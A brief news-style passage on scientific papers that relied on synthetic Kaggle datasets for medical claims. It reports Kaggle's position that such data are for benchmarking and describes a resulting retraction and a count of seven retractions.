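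Kaggle told Retraction Watch that synthetic data are legitimate on its site, but that such datasets are for benchmarking and development, not primary evidence for medical decisions. One researcher defended using the data by citing 25 other articles that also used them. The journal retracted that researcher's paper in April 2026 because the authors couldn't show where the data came from. By July, Gibson's Australian university, QUT (2026), had counted seven retractions among the articles that used these datasets.
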